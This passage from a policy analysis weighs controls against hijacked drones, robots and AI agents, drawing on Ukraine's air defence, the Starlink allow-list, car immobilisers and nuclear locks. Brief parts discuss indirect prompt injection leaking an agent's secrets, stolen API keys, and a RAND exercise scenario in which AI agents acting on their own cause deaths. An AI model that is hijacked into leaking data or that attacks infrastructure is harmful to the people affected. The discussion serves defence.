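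All these rates come from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in reporting success. The rates also include drones that Ukraine jammed, which can still crash into buildings.

High interception rates against drones don't carry over to ballistic missiles. Ukraine stopped only 26 Russian ballistic missiles between September and November, or 8%, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). In October alone it shot down 2,688 jet Shaheds and 4,455 conventional attack drones and decoys, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). Thousands of interceptor drones are of little use against a missile that falls at several times the speed of sound.

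The ministry also reports that Ukraine neutralised more than 43,000 small tactical drones that month. These resemble the drones that gangs and insurgents are most likely to get hold of, but the interception rate is unknown without the number launched.

Ukraine's record partly supports the hopeful argument, because its defenders kept pace with a large rise in attacks. But they did so in wartime, with aircraft, missile batteries, mobile gun teams, jammers and interceptor drones, and they could learn from attacks almost every night. A country that faced one serious attack with stolen drones every ten years would have little reason to maintain such a defence and few chances to practise.

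### American bases and ships

American forces in the Middle East had better equipment than most defenders and faced much smaller attacks. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes an army brigade that guarded eight bases. Between October 2023 and February 2024, the brigade shot down 93 of about 115 drones, or 81%. The drones usually came one or two at a time. The largest attack had five, which arrived 15 minutes apart.

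The main difficulty was time. Most of the brigade's radars had a range of only about four miles, and soldiers had between 30 seconds and two minutes to detect a drone, identify it and fire. At first they had to confirm by sight or electronic signature that a drone was hostile. Later they treated anything that flew like an enemy drone as hostile if no American aircraft should have been in that airspace. The base with the best radars, which had a range of 12 miles, stopped 39 drones in a row. At Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan also attacked in this period, a drone killed three soldiers after the crew saw it on radar but dismissed it as too far away or possibly a bird.

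The brigade also had too few Coyotes, its most reliable interceptors, to cover all its bases, so it moved them between bases almost every day. It could do this because attacks were small and nobody was attacking the supply routes. The US Army had bought only 172 Coyotes in 2022 and 203 in 2023.

Pettyjohn and Campbell tested a harder case in a war game about Taiwan. On Yonaguni, a Japanese island of less than 11 square miles, American units could protect one another and had ample defences against the first two of three scripted Chinese attacks. On Mindanao in the Philippines, the bases were about 100 miles apart, and the Americans did not have enough defences to cover them. The players chose their own deployments, but the attacks and weapons were partly imaginary, so the exercise is better evidence of how distance affects defence than of how a real attack would turn out.

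A weapon that can stop many drones at once may be part of the answer. Pettyjohn and Campbell argue that high-power microwaves, which damage electronics, are the only effective defence against large swarms of small drones. Microwave weapons work only at very short range, so each site would still need its own weapon. The Pentagon spent $3.3 billion over ten years on microwave and laser weapons, but none had reached full operational use by September 2025.

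### What an interception costs

Drones cost far less than the missiles used to stop them. Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that a Shahed-136 drone costs $20,000 to $50,000, a Coyote interceptor $126,500, and a Patriot missile $4.2 million. In the Red Sea, American forces shot down about 480 drones between November 2023 and January 2025, and the navy used more than $1 billion worth of interceptors during the campaign. That works out to over $2 million per drone, which is an overestimate because the ships were also shooting at missiles.

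Cheaper weapons exist. A guided rocket costs about $25,000, and a 20-millimetre shell costs $80. One second of fire from an army gun that shoots 3,000 to 4,500 shells a minute would cost $4,000 to $6,000. Ukrainian interceptor drones cost a few thousand dollars each in 2025, so even if half of them miss, an interception costs less than the Shahed it stops. But a gun protects only what is near it, so a country that relies on guns needs more of them.

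Interceptors for diverted drones should be judged by whether they cost less than the damage they prevent and whether the defender can afford enough of them. The drone's price is a poor yardstick because a thief may have paid nothing for it, and any interceptor would then cost more than the attack. Shooting down 100 stolen drones with one Coyote each would cost $12.65 million, which a government could easily pay to save a refinery. Keeping 100 Coyotes at each of 1,000 sites would cost $12.65 billion, not counting radars and crews, and most would never be fired.

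### Whether the drone will always get through

In *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) examined the engineering of radars and air defences and found that drones do not automatically give attackers an advantage over a country with modern, connected defences. Radar operators can adjust their filters to detect slow aircraft, and raised or airborne radars can detect low-flying ones. Better sensors and data processing also help defenders as much as attackers.

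They also argue that defences can cope with large numbers of drones. The Russian Pantsir system can fire 750 cannon rounds before it has to reload, and some modern shells release a cloud of metal pellets in front of the target. Between 2018 and 2020, Russian defences in Syria disabled more than 150 drones. But the Pantsir uses up its 750 rounds in 18 seconds of firing. If it needs 50 rounds per drone (an invented figure), it can stop 15 before it reloads, and the sixteenth may get through.

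The study covers only armed drones heavier than 600 kilograms, because Calcara and colleagues thought small drones had too little range and payload to matter beyond the immediate battle. Ukraine's 2025 strike on Russian airbases, in which small drones destroyed bombers, is strong evidence against that view. The finding is therefore reassuring about a stolen Reaper sent across a defended border, but it has little bearing on a hundred small drones released a mile from a power station.

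### Civilian sites

Almost no civilian site has air defences. The nearby machines that have not been diverted are delivery robots, cars and cleaning robots, and most of them could not stop a drone even if they detected it. Police and private guards also have fewer options than soldiers. Pettyjohn and Campbell left the United States out of their study partly because many agencies share responsibility there and the law restricts how they can act against drones. Guns and missiles are dangerous to use over a city because what they fire falls back to the ground. Jamming is safer, but the militias' drones in Iraq and Syria followed preprogrammed routes without a radio link, so jammers had no effect on them.

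There are also many more sites to defend. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals and almost 100,000 public schools. If 0.001% of the fleet is hostile, stationing a force equal to the attacker's at every hospital would take 6% of the fleet, and doing the same at every school would take nearly all of it. No government would do this. It would protect a few hundred of the most dangerous or valuable places and accept the risk elsewhere, so an attacker who only wants to kill people could choose a place without that protection.

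Some protection doesn't depend on the number of attackers. A concrete roof over a fuel tank works against the tenth small drone almost as well as against the first, and people can shelter if they have a few minutes' warning. Software that keeps machines out of certain areas would need no defenders, as long as the thief can't remove it.

Preparing thousands of machines for one attack may let the police find them in one place, unless the attacker hijacks them where they already are. This is probably a civilian defence's best chance against physical theft, and it depends more on informants and tracking than on the number of machines that have not been diverted.

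### Finding and fixing software flaws

The loyal majority has much better prospects on computer networks, where an agent can start work anywhere in seconds and defenders can search their own code before releasing it. The security expert Bruce Schneier, whom Garfinkel and Dafoe cite, has suggested that tools may eventually find and fix every flaw in a given program.

AI has made progress in finding and fixing software flaws. In August 2025, AI systems in the final of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software. They fixed 43 of these, and the average cost per task was about $152. Fasano and colleagues reported that in 2026 the organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in real software.

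How much it helps defenders to find 10,000 flaws depends on how many remain, which nobody knows. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, if an attacker later makes the same effort and also finds 10,000, about 900 of those will be ones the defenders missed if the software started with 11,000 flaws, and 9,000 if it started with 100,000. Developers also keep adding code, much of it now written by AI, and some of the new code has flaws. Defenders get closer to the safe end of the model, where they have found nearly every flaw, only if they find flaws faster than developers create them.

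In the model, a flaw also becomes harmless once the defender has found it, but users are safe only after they install the fix, and attackers have learned to exploit that delay. The security company Mandiant calculated that the average time between the release of a fix and the first known attack using the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 5 days in 2023. Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in devices such as firewalls. If half of the remaining unprotected machines get a fix every 32 days, about 26% are still unprotected after 63 days, compared with about 90% after 5 days.

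AI further shortens the time an attacker needs, because it can turn a published fix into a working exploit before users have the update, as it did in Ament and colleagues' Firefox tests. An attacker can learn from a fix where the flaw was, so publishing thousands of fixes also gives attackers thousands of leads. The tests don't show how often criminals do this, but they suggest that finding more flaws can make users who update slowly less safe, at least for a while.

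Defenders gain most where updates arrive automatically. A browser that updates itself within a day gives even a fast attacker little time to exploit a flaw, while a hospital scanner or factory robot that waits months for a technician may be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw. AI agents also remain open to indirect prompt injection, which no patch fully fixes, so deploying more loyal agents adds possible targets without making any of them safer.

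## Which controls reduce the damage

Most civilian sites have no defence against drones or robots, so controls that act before an attack matter a lot there. These controls can reduce the number of machines attackers get, the share that work, or the damage each can do. Because the estimate multiplies these factors, halving any one halves the expected harm. Halving all three would cut it to an eighth, unless attackers can use the same method to get past all three controls.

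### Preventing theft and corrupt sale

An insider can steal most easily if he controls both the weapons and the records. In Australia, military personnel stole an estimated eight rocket launchers between 2002 and 2007 and sold them to criminals in Sydney. The armed forces then barred anyone from entering weapons and explosives stores alone, according to the Small Arms Survey. The US military assigns storage and record-keeping to different people. Storage staff can't see the records, and record-keepers can count the stock only while storage staff watch, so a thief needs an accomplice.

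The survey doesn't include theft rates from before and after either rule was introduced, so the size of the effect is unknown. Both rules mainly take staff time. Neither helps much when a corrupt general can give orders to both people, or when crowds loot the depot.

Storing the parts of a weapon separately makes theft less useful. The US military gives its strictest protection to portable missiles stored with their launchers, or close enough to them for quick assembly. An army could likewise keep drones, warheads and control keys in three different places, although it would need longer to prepare the drones in an emergency.

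Two-person rules also suit AI models. Anthropic said in May 2025 that access to its model weights required a second person's approval, and that it limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. If the limit were, for example, one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 16 days to copy a 1,400-gigabyte model, which would give security staff time to notice. The limit doesn't protect copies that a company has already sent to customers, and Miqu leaked from such a copy.

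Serial numbers mainly help investigators after a theft. End-use monitoring can improve records, as it did in Ukraine, without necessarily reducing leaks.

### Locks on cars and tractors

A thief can't use a stolen machine to do harm if he can't make it work. The best measurements of how much this kind of lock helps come from cars. An immobiliser stops the engine from starting unless the car detects a coded chip in the key, and the EU has required one in new cars since 1998. The economists Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard estimated that immobilisers cut car theft in the Netherlands by about 40% between 1995 and 2008, at a cost of roughly €1,500 per theft prevented. Their estimate accounts for thieves who switched to older cars without the device.

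Hyundai and Kia were slow to fit immobilisers in the United States. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) reports that the device was standard on 26% of the two companies' 2015 models and 96% of other makers'. Videos on social media then showed people how to steal the cars. In the worst months, the cars most at risk had theft claims at a yearly rate of more than 37 per 1,000, while the average for all makes stayed below 3.

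In February 2023 Hyundai and Kia began offering a free software update for almost 4 million Hyundais and 4.5 million Kias, according to Automotive Dive. If the driver locks an updated car with the key fob, it will start only with the key in the ignition. Updated cars had 46% fewer theft claims than eligible cars without the update, and 52% fewer claims for theft of the whole vehicle. They also had 50% more vandalism claims, possibly because thieves broke in and then couldn't start the car.

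The 46% figure may overstate how well the update protects cars. Owners chose whether to get it, and those who did may also have parked more carefully. The Highway Loss Data Institute adjusted for the model, the location and the driver's age, but it had no measure of how careful owners were. Some thieves may also have moved on to cars without the update, which would widen the gap without preventing any thefts.

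Many owners never got the update. IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024) reports that 30% of the eligible Hyundais in the institute's database had it by the end of 2023. A year later the share was 41%. If 41% of cars are 46% less likely to be stolen and the rest are unaffected, total thefts fall by about 19%. Theft claims for the eligible Hyundais fell by 71% from their peak in mid-2023 to December 2024, so something else must have contributed. Claims for cars without the update fell too, and the institute suggests that thieves may have lost interest in both brands.

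Remote locks can also work after a theft. In 2022 Russian soldiers took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol and moved them about 1,100 kilometres to Chechnya. Someone then disabled them remotely, according to DW, which relied on a CNN report with one unnamed source. A caption in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* (Reichenberger, 2022) describes only "some" of the equipment as disabled. The lock probably made the machines useless for farming, at least for a while, but CNN's source said the thieves could still make money by selling them for parts and seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock.

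A thief can defeat this kind of lock by blocking the machine's antenna before the order arrives. A maker can prevent that by building machines that stop unless they receive fresh permission from a server every day. But then a network failure also stops lawful owners' machines. Embodied, the maker of a children's robot called Moxie, ran out of money in December 2024 and warned owners that the robots would stop working because they depended on its servers.

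### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have the strictest locks. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, installed on American nuclear weapons in Europe, where allied troops often had custody of them. A crew can't arm such a weapon without a code held by higher command. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong codes, and designers put the lock deep inside the weapon so that a thief can't easily wire around it.

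These locks keep the weapon unusable until someone enters the code. They need no radio link, so a thief gains nothing by jamming signals or hiding the weapon underground. There is no measured success rate because nobody has stolen an American weapon and tried to set it off.

People can also weaken a lock for convenience. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote that the Air Force kept the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977 because it feared delay in a war. The Air Force denies this. The Minuteman code system was separate from the locks on the weapons in Europe, but an army that finds codes a nuisance could weaken the locks on its drones in the same way.

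The United States has only a few thousand nuclear weapons, so it can afford an expensive lock and careful custody for each. Adding a security chip to 10 million drones a year, at an invented price of $20 per chip, would cost $200 million a year. That is probably affordable, but the chip would not be buried as deep in the drone as a nuclear lock is in its weapon, and someone would have to deliver codes to thousands of units at the front.

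### The Starlink allow-list

The largest recent test of revocation involved terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which connects much of the Ukrainian army. Starlink was never officially on sale in Russia, but Russian troops obtained terminals through other countries and registered them to front men. Late in 2025 they began equipping large numbers of attack drones with terminals, which made the drones hard to jam and let pilots steer them far behind the front. On 27 January 2026 a drone reportedly guided this way killed six people on a passenger train, according to The Insider's *No connection*.

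SpaceX first cut off Starlink terminals that moved faster than 90 kilometres an hour. On 2 February Ukraine introduced an allow-list, which it compiles and SpaceX enforces. A terminal in the country works only if its identifiers are on the list. Civilians register at post offices and public service centres, and the army has a separate channel (Khimich 2026, *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*).

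Ordinary revocation requires knowing which units the enemy has, and Ukraine didn't know. With an allow-list, Ukraine only had to identify its own Starlink terminals, and all others lost service. This was still a big job because Ukraine had about 200,000 terminals, and only half had come through official channels. Some Ukrainian troops lost service because they had not submitted their private terminals in time, according to UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working*.

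The block had its clearest effect on the drones. Rubikon, a Russian drone unit, had regularly published videos of strikes 50 to 250 kilometres behind the front. The Insider found no such videos from the start of February up to the time of writing, and Ukrainian soldiers noticed that one type of drone had disappeared. The Institute for the Study of War concluded in *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* that the block was already making it harder for Russia to hit supply lines.

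The effect on the ground war is much less certain. Ukraine's general staff counted 338 clashes on 1 February and no more than 200 a day over the following week. But Russian attacks averaged about 180 a day over January and February, so the count fell from an unusually high level to an ordinary one. Estimates of the land Ukraine retook in those days range from 49 to more than 200 square kilometres.

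Russia advanced by an average of 2.9 square kilometres a day in the first four months of 2026, down from 9.76 a year earlier, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026). The institute attributes the slowdown to several causes, including Russia's loss of Starlink, better Ukrainian planning and more strikes behind Russian lines. The Atlantic Council's *Ukrainian battlefield gains expose Russia’s communications problems* puts more weight on Russia's command and communications troubles. The institute's explanation fits the timing better, because Ukraine had begun killing Rubikon's drone operators by August 2025, months before Russia lost Starlink.

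Russian troops fell back on radios, field telephones, fibre-optic cable and Russian satellite dishes. The dishes are large, and a Ukrainian expert told The Insider that they often revealed the positions of command posts. Ukraine's defence minister called the block a "catastrophe" for the enemy. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, expected it to cause inconvenience and inefficiency but not a collapse of command. The fact that troops found substitutes supports her view.

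Russia also got terminals back onto the list by paying Ukrainians to register them in their own names and, according to Ukrainian officials, by blackmailing the families of prisoners of war into doing so. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, arrested a man in Dnipro who had registered more than 1,000 terminals through straw buyers at post offices. In another case, it found that two agents had registered 76 terminals with forged passports and a postal worker's help. The SBU was still making such arrests in August, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s security service breaks up two schemes registering Starlink terminals for Russia* (2026).

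Khimich concludes that a service open to civilians on a mass scale can't reliably keep out hostile armies. He is right that some hostile users will get in, but an imperfect control can still be worth having. The Dnipro agent's terminals equalled about 0.5% of all those in Ukraine, and the security service cut them off when it caught him. How badly the list failed depends on how many terminals Russia had before the block, and no reliable figure seems to exist. If it had 10,000, this agent restored a tenth of them, at least for a while.

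### Machines that can do less

How much harm a hijacker can cause with a working machine depends partly on what the machine can do. Vermeer and colleagues borrow the principle of "least functionality" from computer security. A robot should have only the features its job requires, and its maker should have to justify any others. For example, a robot that never handles objects needs no hands, and one that helps elderly people out of bed may need a limit on its grip strength.

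Speed limits can reduce damage by a larger proportion than they reduce speed, because the energy of a collision grows with the square of speed. A 60-kilogram robot has 30 joules of kinetic energy at one metre a second and 270 at three. A limit set in the robot's own software fails if a hijacker controls that software. A weak motor or a low gear would still limit the robot's speed, as would a cap that someone else enforces, such as SpaceX's 90-kilometre-an-hour limit on Starlink terminals.

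Another control is to limit a robot's onboard computing power. If its chips are too weak to run a capable AI model, a hijacker who wants it to act intelligently has to control it over a network, which defenders can cut. This protection may not last, because models that fit on small chips keep improving. The limit also makes the robot less capable for its owner whenever the connection fails.

These measures rest on engineering arguments, and there is no record of attacks to test them against. They also have an economic cost, because a robot that can cook, clean and carry is worth more than one that only vacuums, but the same range of abilities makes it more dangerous. Vermeer and colleagues find that few, if any, comprehensive restrictions on combining abilities would avoid hurting economic competitiveness. They favour specialised robots and rules that depend on where a robot works, so that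 a vacuum cleaner would be allowed in most homes and offices but not in a military command centre. Even then, a company could obey the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, and inspectors would struggle to check millions of machines.

Russell's narrower proposal is that manufacturers of remotely piloted weapons leave out any connection between the onboard processor and the firing circuit. New software could then fly the weapon but not fire it, so a group that stole 1,000 of them would still need people to fire them. Thieves might solder in the connection, but they would have to do it on each weapon.

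The proposal works best for drones that shoot or drop bombs. Many small attack drones explode when they hit something, so software that steers an armed drone into a person doesn't have to send a firing signal. Those drones would need an arming switch that only a pilot's signal can operate. The proposal also does nothing about home-made weapons, so Russell wants makers of civilian drones to check their customers and build in kill switches, and he wants states to watch for bulk purchases of parts.

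### Safer updates and varied designs

A company that updates its whole fleet at once can break or lose control of the whole fleet the same way. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with a faulty update. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines needed repair by hand. This was an accident, but an attacker who controlled the same channel could have reached the same computers. CrowdStrike later promised to release such updates in stages.

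If a maker sends each update to 1% of a million robots and waits a day before sending it to the rest, a visibly harmful update reaches 10,000 robots instead of all of them. The delay also means that most robots get urgent fixes later. A staged rollout fails if the hostile code does nothing visibly harmful during the trial. In 2020, Russian spies hid a backdoor in updates from the software company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed them, and months passed before anyone noticed.

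Vermeer and colleagues propose that robots accept updates only at rest and through a cable at an authorised charging station. This would block attackers who reach robots by radio and prevent changes while a robot is working. A household robot that charges every night would get fixes within a day, which is fast enough for many flaws but too slow for an infection that spreads like Mirai. The cable gives no protection if an attacker has seized the maker's servers or the maker is hostile.

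A buyer can also limit a mass hijacking by using several designs, but different brands may share software, as they did in the XCPE case. Using designs with separate software requires more spare parts, more training and more programs to patch, and a small buyer may not be able to maintain all of the designs.

### Beacons and no-go zones

Defenders lose time working out whether an approaching machine is hostile. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that robots broadcast their location and status, so that guards can focus on machines that broadcast nothing or give a false position. The United States and the EU already require many civilian drones to broadcast an identity and location. A home-made drone can fly without broadcasting. If a drone is hijacked, it may still broadcast a valid identity, so its beacon helps only once the owner or maker has reported the hijacking.

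Transmitters around a refinery could also signal robots to keep away. In Vermeer and colleagues' scheme, a faulty robot would first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and then go to a safe place and shut down. These rules would survive a hijacking only if they were in a separate chip with its own connection to the motors. But an attacker could set up a fake transmitter to keep emergency robots away from a fire.

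Manufacturers may drop flight limits that the law does not require. The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, used to block flights near American airports and other sensitive places. In January 2025 it replaced most of these blocks with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. DJI argued that the decision to fly belonged to the operator.

### Controls on AI agents

AI providers can check who their customers are, but the Starlink case suggests that people will get round the checks by paying strangers to open accounts, as some did to register satellite terminals. Anthropic reported 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which shows that large numbers can get through. Strict checks also burden honest customers and give the provider sensitive documents that thieves may want. These checks are easiest to justify for the most dangerous abilities, where the provider has fewer customers to examine.

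Narrow permissions limit what a hijacked agent can do. The programmer Simon Willison points out that an agent can leak secrets when it has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the leak. An agent that summarises a user's email, for example, may not need to send messages or open web pages. This applies the least-functionality principle to software, and it has the same drawback, because an agent that can't send email is less useful.

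People who see dozens of approval requests soon stop reading them. Instead of asking the user to approve each risky step, developers can confine the agent to certain files and websites and ask only when it needs something else. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that this cut permission requests by 84% in its own use of Claude Code. The figure measures convenience and is not evidence that fewer attacks succeeded.

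Spending limits cap the loss from a stolen key. AISI put the price of a long hacking run with GLM-5.2 at $46. Sysdig thought a victim might lose $46,000 a day, which would pay for 1,000 of these runs. A key limited to $500 would pay for only 10, so a thief would need about 100 such keys to make 1,000 runs. The limit also stops the owner's agents, perhaps in the middle of an urgent job.

An owner who knows a key has been stolen can revoke it in seconds, but many owners don't know or don't act. The security company GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed keys, reported in 2025 that 70% of the keys and passwords it had found in public code in 2022 still worked. Keys that expire after an hour stop working even if nobody notices the theft, although a thief with lasting access to the owner's computer can collect each new one. Neither measure affects an open-weight model running on the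 thief's own computers.

### Weapons without a radio link

Armies want drones that keep working when the enemy jams their radio. But a drone that works without a radio link can also miss an order to shut down. Autonomy makes a stolen weapon more useful to the thief and removes the simplest way for its owner to disable it.

Permission that expires can solve part of this problem. Suppose a depot holds 10,000 drones, and soldiers load a 24-hour code into only the 200 they will fly that day. A thief who takes 1,000 drones at random gets about 20 that work, and those stop working within 24 hours. Each drone checks the code against its own clock, so it needs no radio in flight. As with nuclear weapons, the thief has to obtain permission, and avoiding a shutdown order isn't enough.

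If the codes expire daily, a unit cut off from headquarters for more than a day would lose the use of its drones, perhaps when it needed them most. Commanders could issue codes that last a month, but then far more of the stolen drones would work. Expiry also does little to stop an enemy who captures a drone in flight and reuses it within hours.

A thief may be able to get a working drone by replacing the locked electronics with an ordinary flight controller. But if the chip keeps the army's targeting software encrypted, the lock would still protect that software, which adds more to the harm than the frames and motors anyone can buy. This protection would last at least until equally good software is available to download.

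### Off-switches as targets

Whoever controls an off-switch can use it against the lawful owner. On 14 October 2026, eight months after the block on Russian terminals, Ukrainian drones began to lose their Starlink connection above 160 km/h. The limit fell to 60–80 km/h the next day and rose again the day after, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). Several operations failed. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that SpaceX acted without warning at the request of the White House, which was in a dispute with Zelensky.

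A speed limit that had protected Ukraine in February hurt it in October because a foreign company and government controlled it. Nobody had hacked the system or stolen the terminals, but an enemy who broke into such a system could do the same or worse. Armies therefore have a reason to avoid equipment that others can switch off, so each use of an off-switch may make the next one less effective. Russia is building its own satellite network, Rassvet (Katola, 2026, *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company can switch off*), and Meduza advises Ukraine's commanders to look for a replacement too.

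Tracking devices have a similar weakness. Some American military units put radio tags in their guns to speed up inventories and prevent theft. The Associated Press reported in 2021 that thieves could copy the tags, and that an enemy could detect them from much farther away than the suppliers had claimed, which could reveal where soldiers were.

Limiting how many robots the shutdown switch can disable each day can reduce the harm an attacker could do with it. If thieves take 0.1% of a million robots a year, the maker needs to disable about three a day. A limit of 100 a day would be more than enough for ordinary theft, and an attacker would need 27 years to disable the whole fleet. But in a mass hijacking, the maker would have to disable far more than 100. An override that requires approval from several people in different organisations would allow this, but would delay the shutdown when minutes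 matter.

### RAND's crisis exercises

In 2025 RAND ran four exercises about an attack carried out with hijacked machines. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials, played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later the players learn that AI agents acting on their own are responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the players' choices depended most on whom they blamed.

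If China was behind the attack, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the cause was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They could not do all of these things together, so a wrong guess would have been harmful. They also looked for steps that made sense in every case, such as protecting military communications, isolating suspect data centres and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots.

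All four groups of players wanted to shut down infected machines and leave the rest running, but thought the government had little ability to do so. The government would need to know which machines were where, and to reach the companies that made them, some of which were abroad. Players also asked whether a shutdown switch would still work in a hijacked machine, and some wanted a physical switch built in. Two groups discussed the risk to security and civil rights if the government could switch off so many products.

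The exercises can't show how likely such an attack is, because RAND wrote the scenario. They are better evidence of what officials would lack during one. Most of that is information, such as who owns a robot and who can stop it, which a government could start collecting before any attack.

### What is already law or standard practice

By late 2026, governments required some of these controls for cars and civilian drones, but most of those for general-purpose robots were still proposals.

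| Control | Status in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Separate storage and record-keeping staff; two-person access | Military rules in the United States and Australia respectively | Collusion and corrupt commanders |
| End-use monitoring | US law since 1996 for government arms exports | Inspectors can't easily work near a front |
| Immobilisers | EU law for new cars since 1998; no federal rule in the United States | Older cars |
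| Coded locks | Long-standing practice for US nuclear weapons | No general rule for drones |
| Ban on shared factory passwords | UK law for connected consumer products since April 2024 | Devices sold earlier |
| Secure software updates | EU law for all new cars since July 2024 | A hostile or hacked manufacturer |
| Identity beacons | US and EU law for many civilian drones since 2024 | Home-made and altered drones |
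| Key revocation and spending limits for AI services | Common features | Customers have to use them; some limits only send a warning |
| Least functionality, wired updates and shutdown receivers for robots | Proposals by Vermeer and colleagues | Economic cost and enforcement |
| Processors kept apart from firing circuits | Proposal by Russell | Weapons that explode on impact |

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will cover many more products, including household robots. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026, and from December 2027 they will have to provide security updates for new products. The act doesn't apply to equipment made only for military use, so an army that wants expiring codes on its drones has to require them in its contracts.
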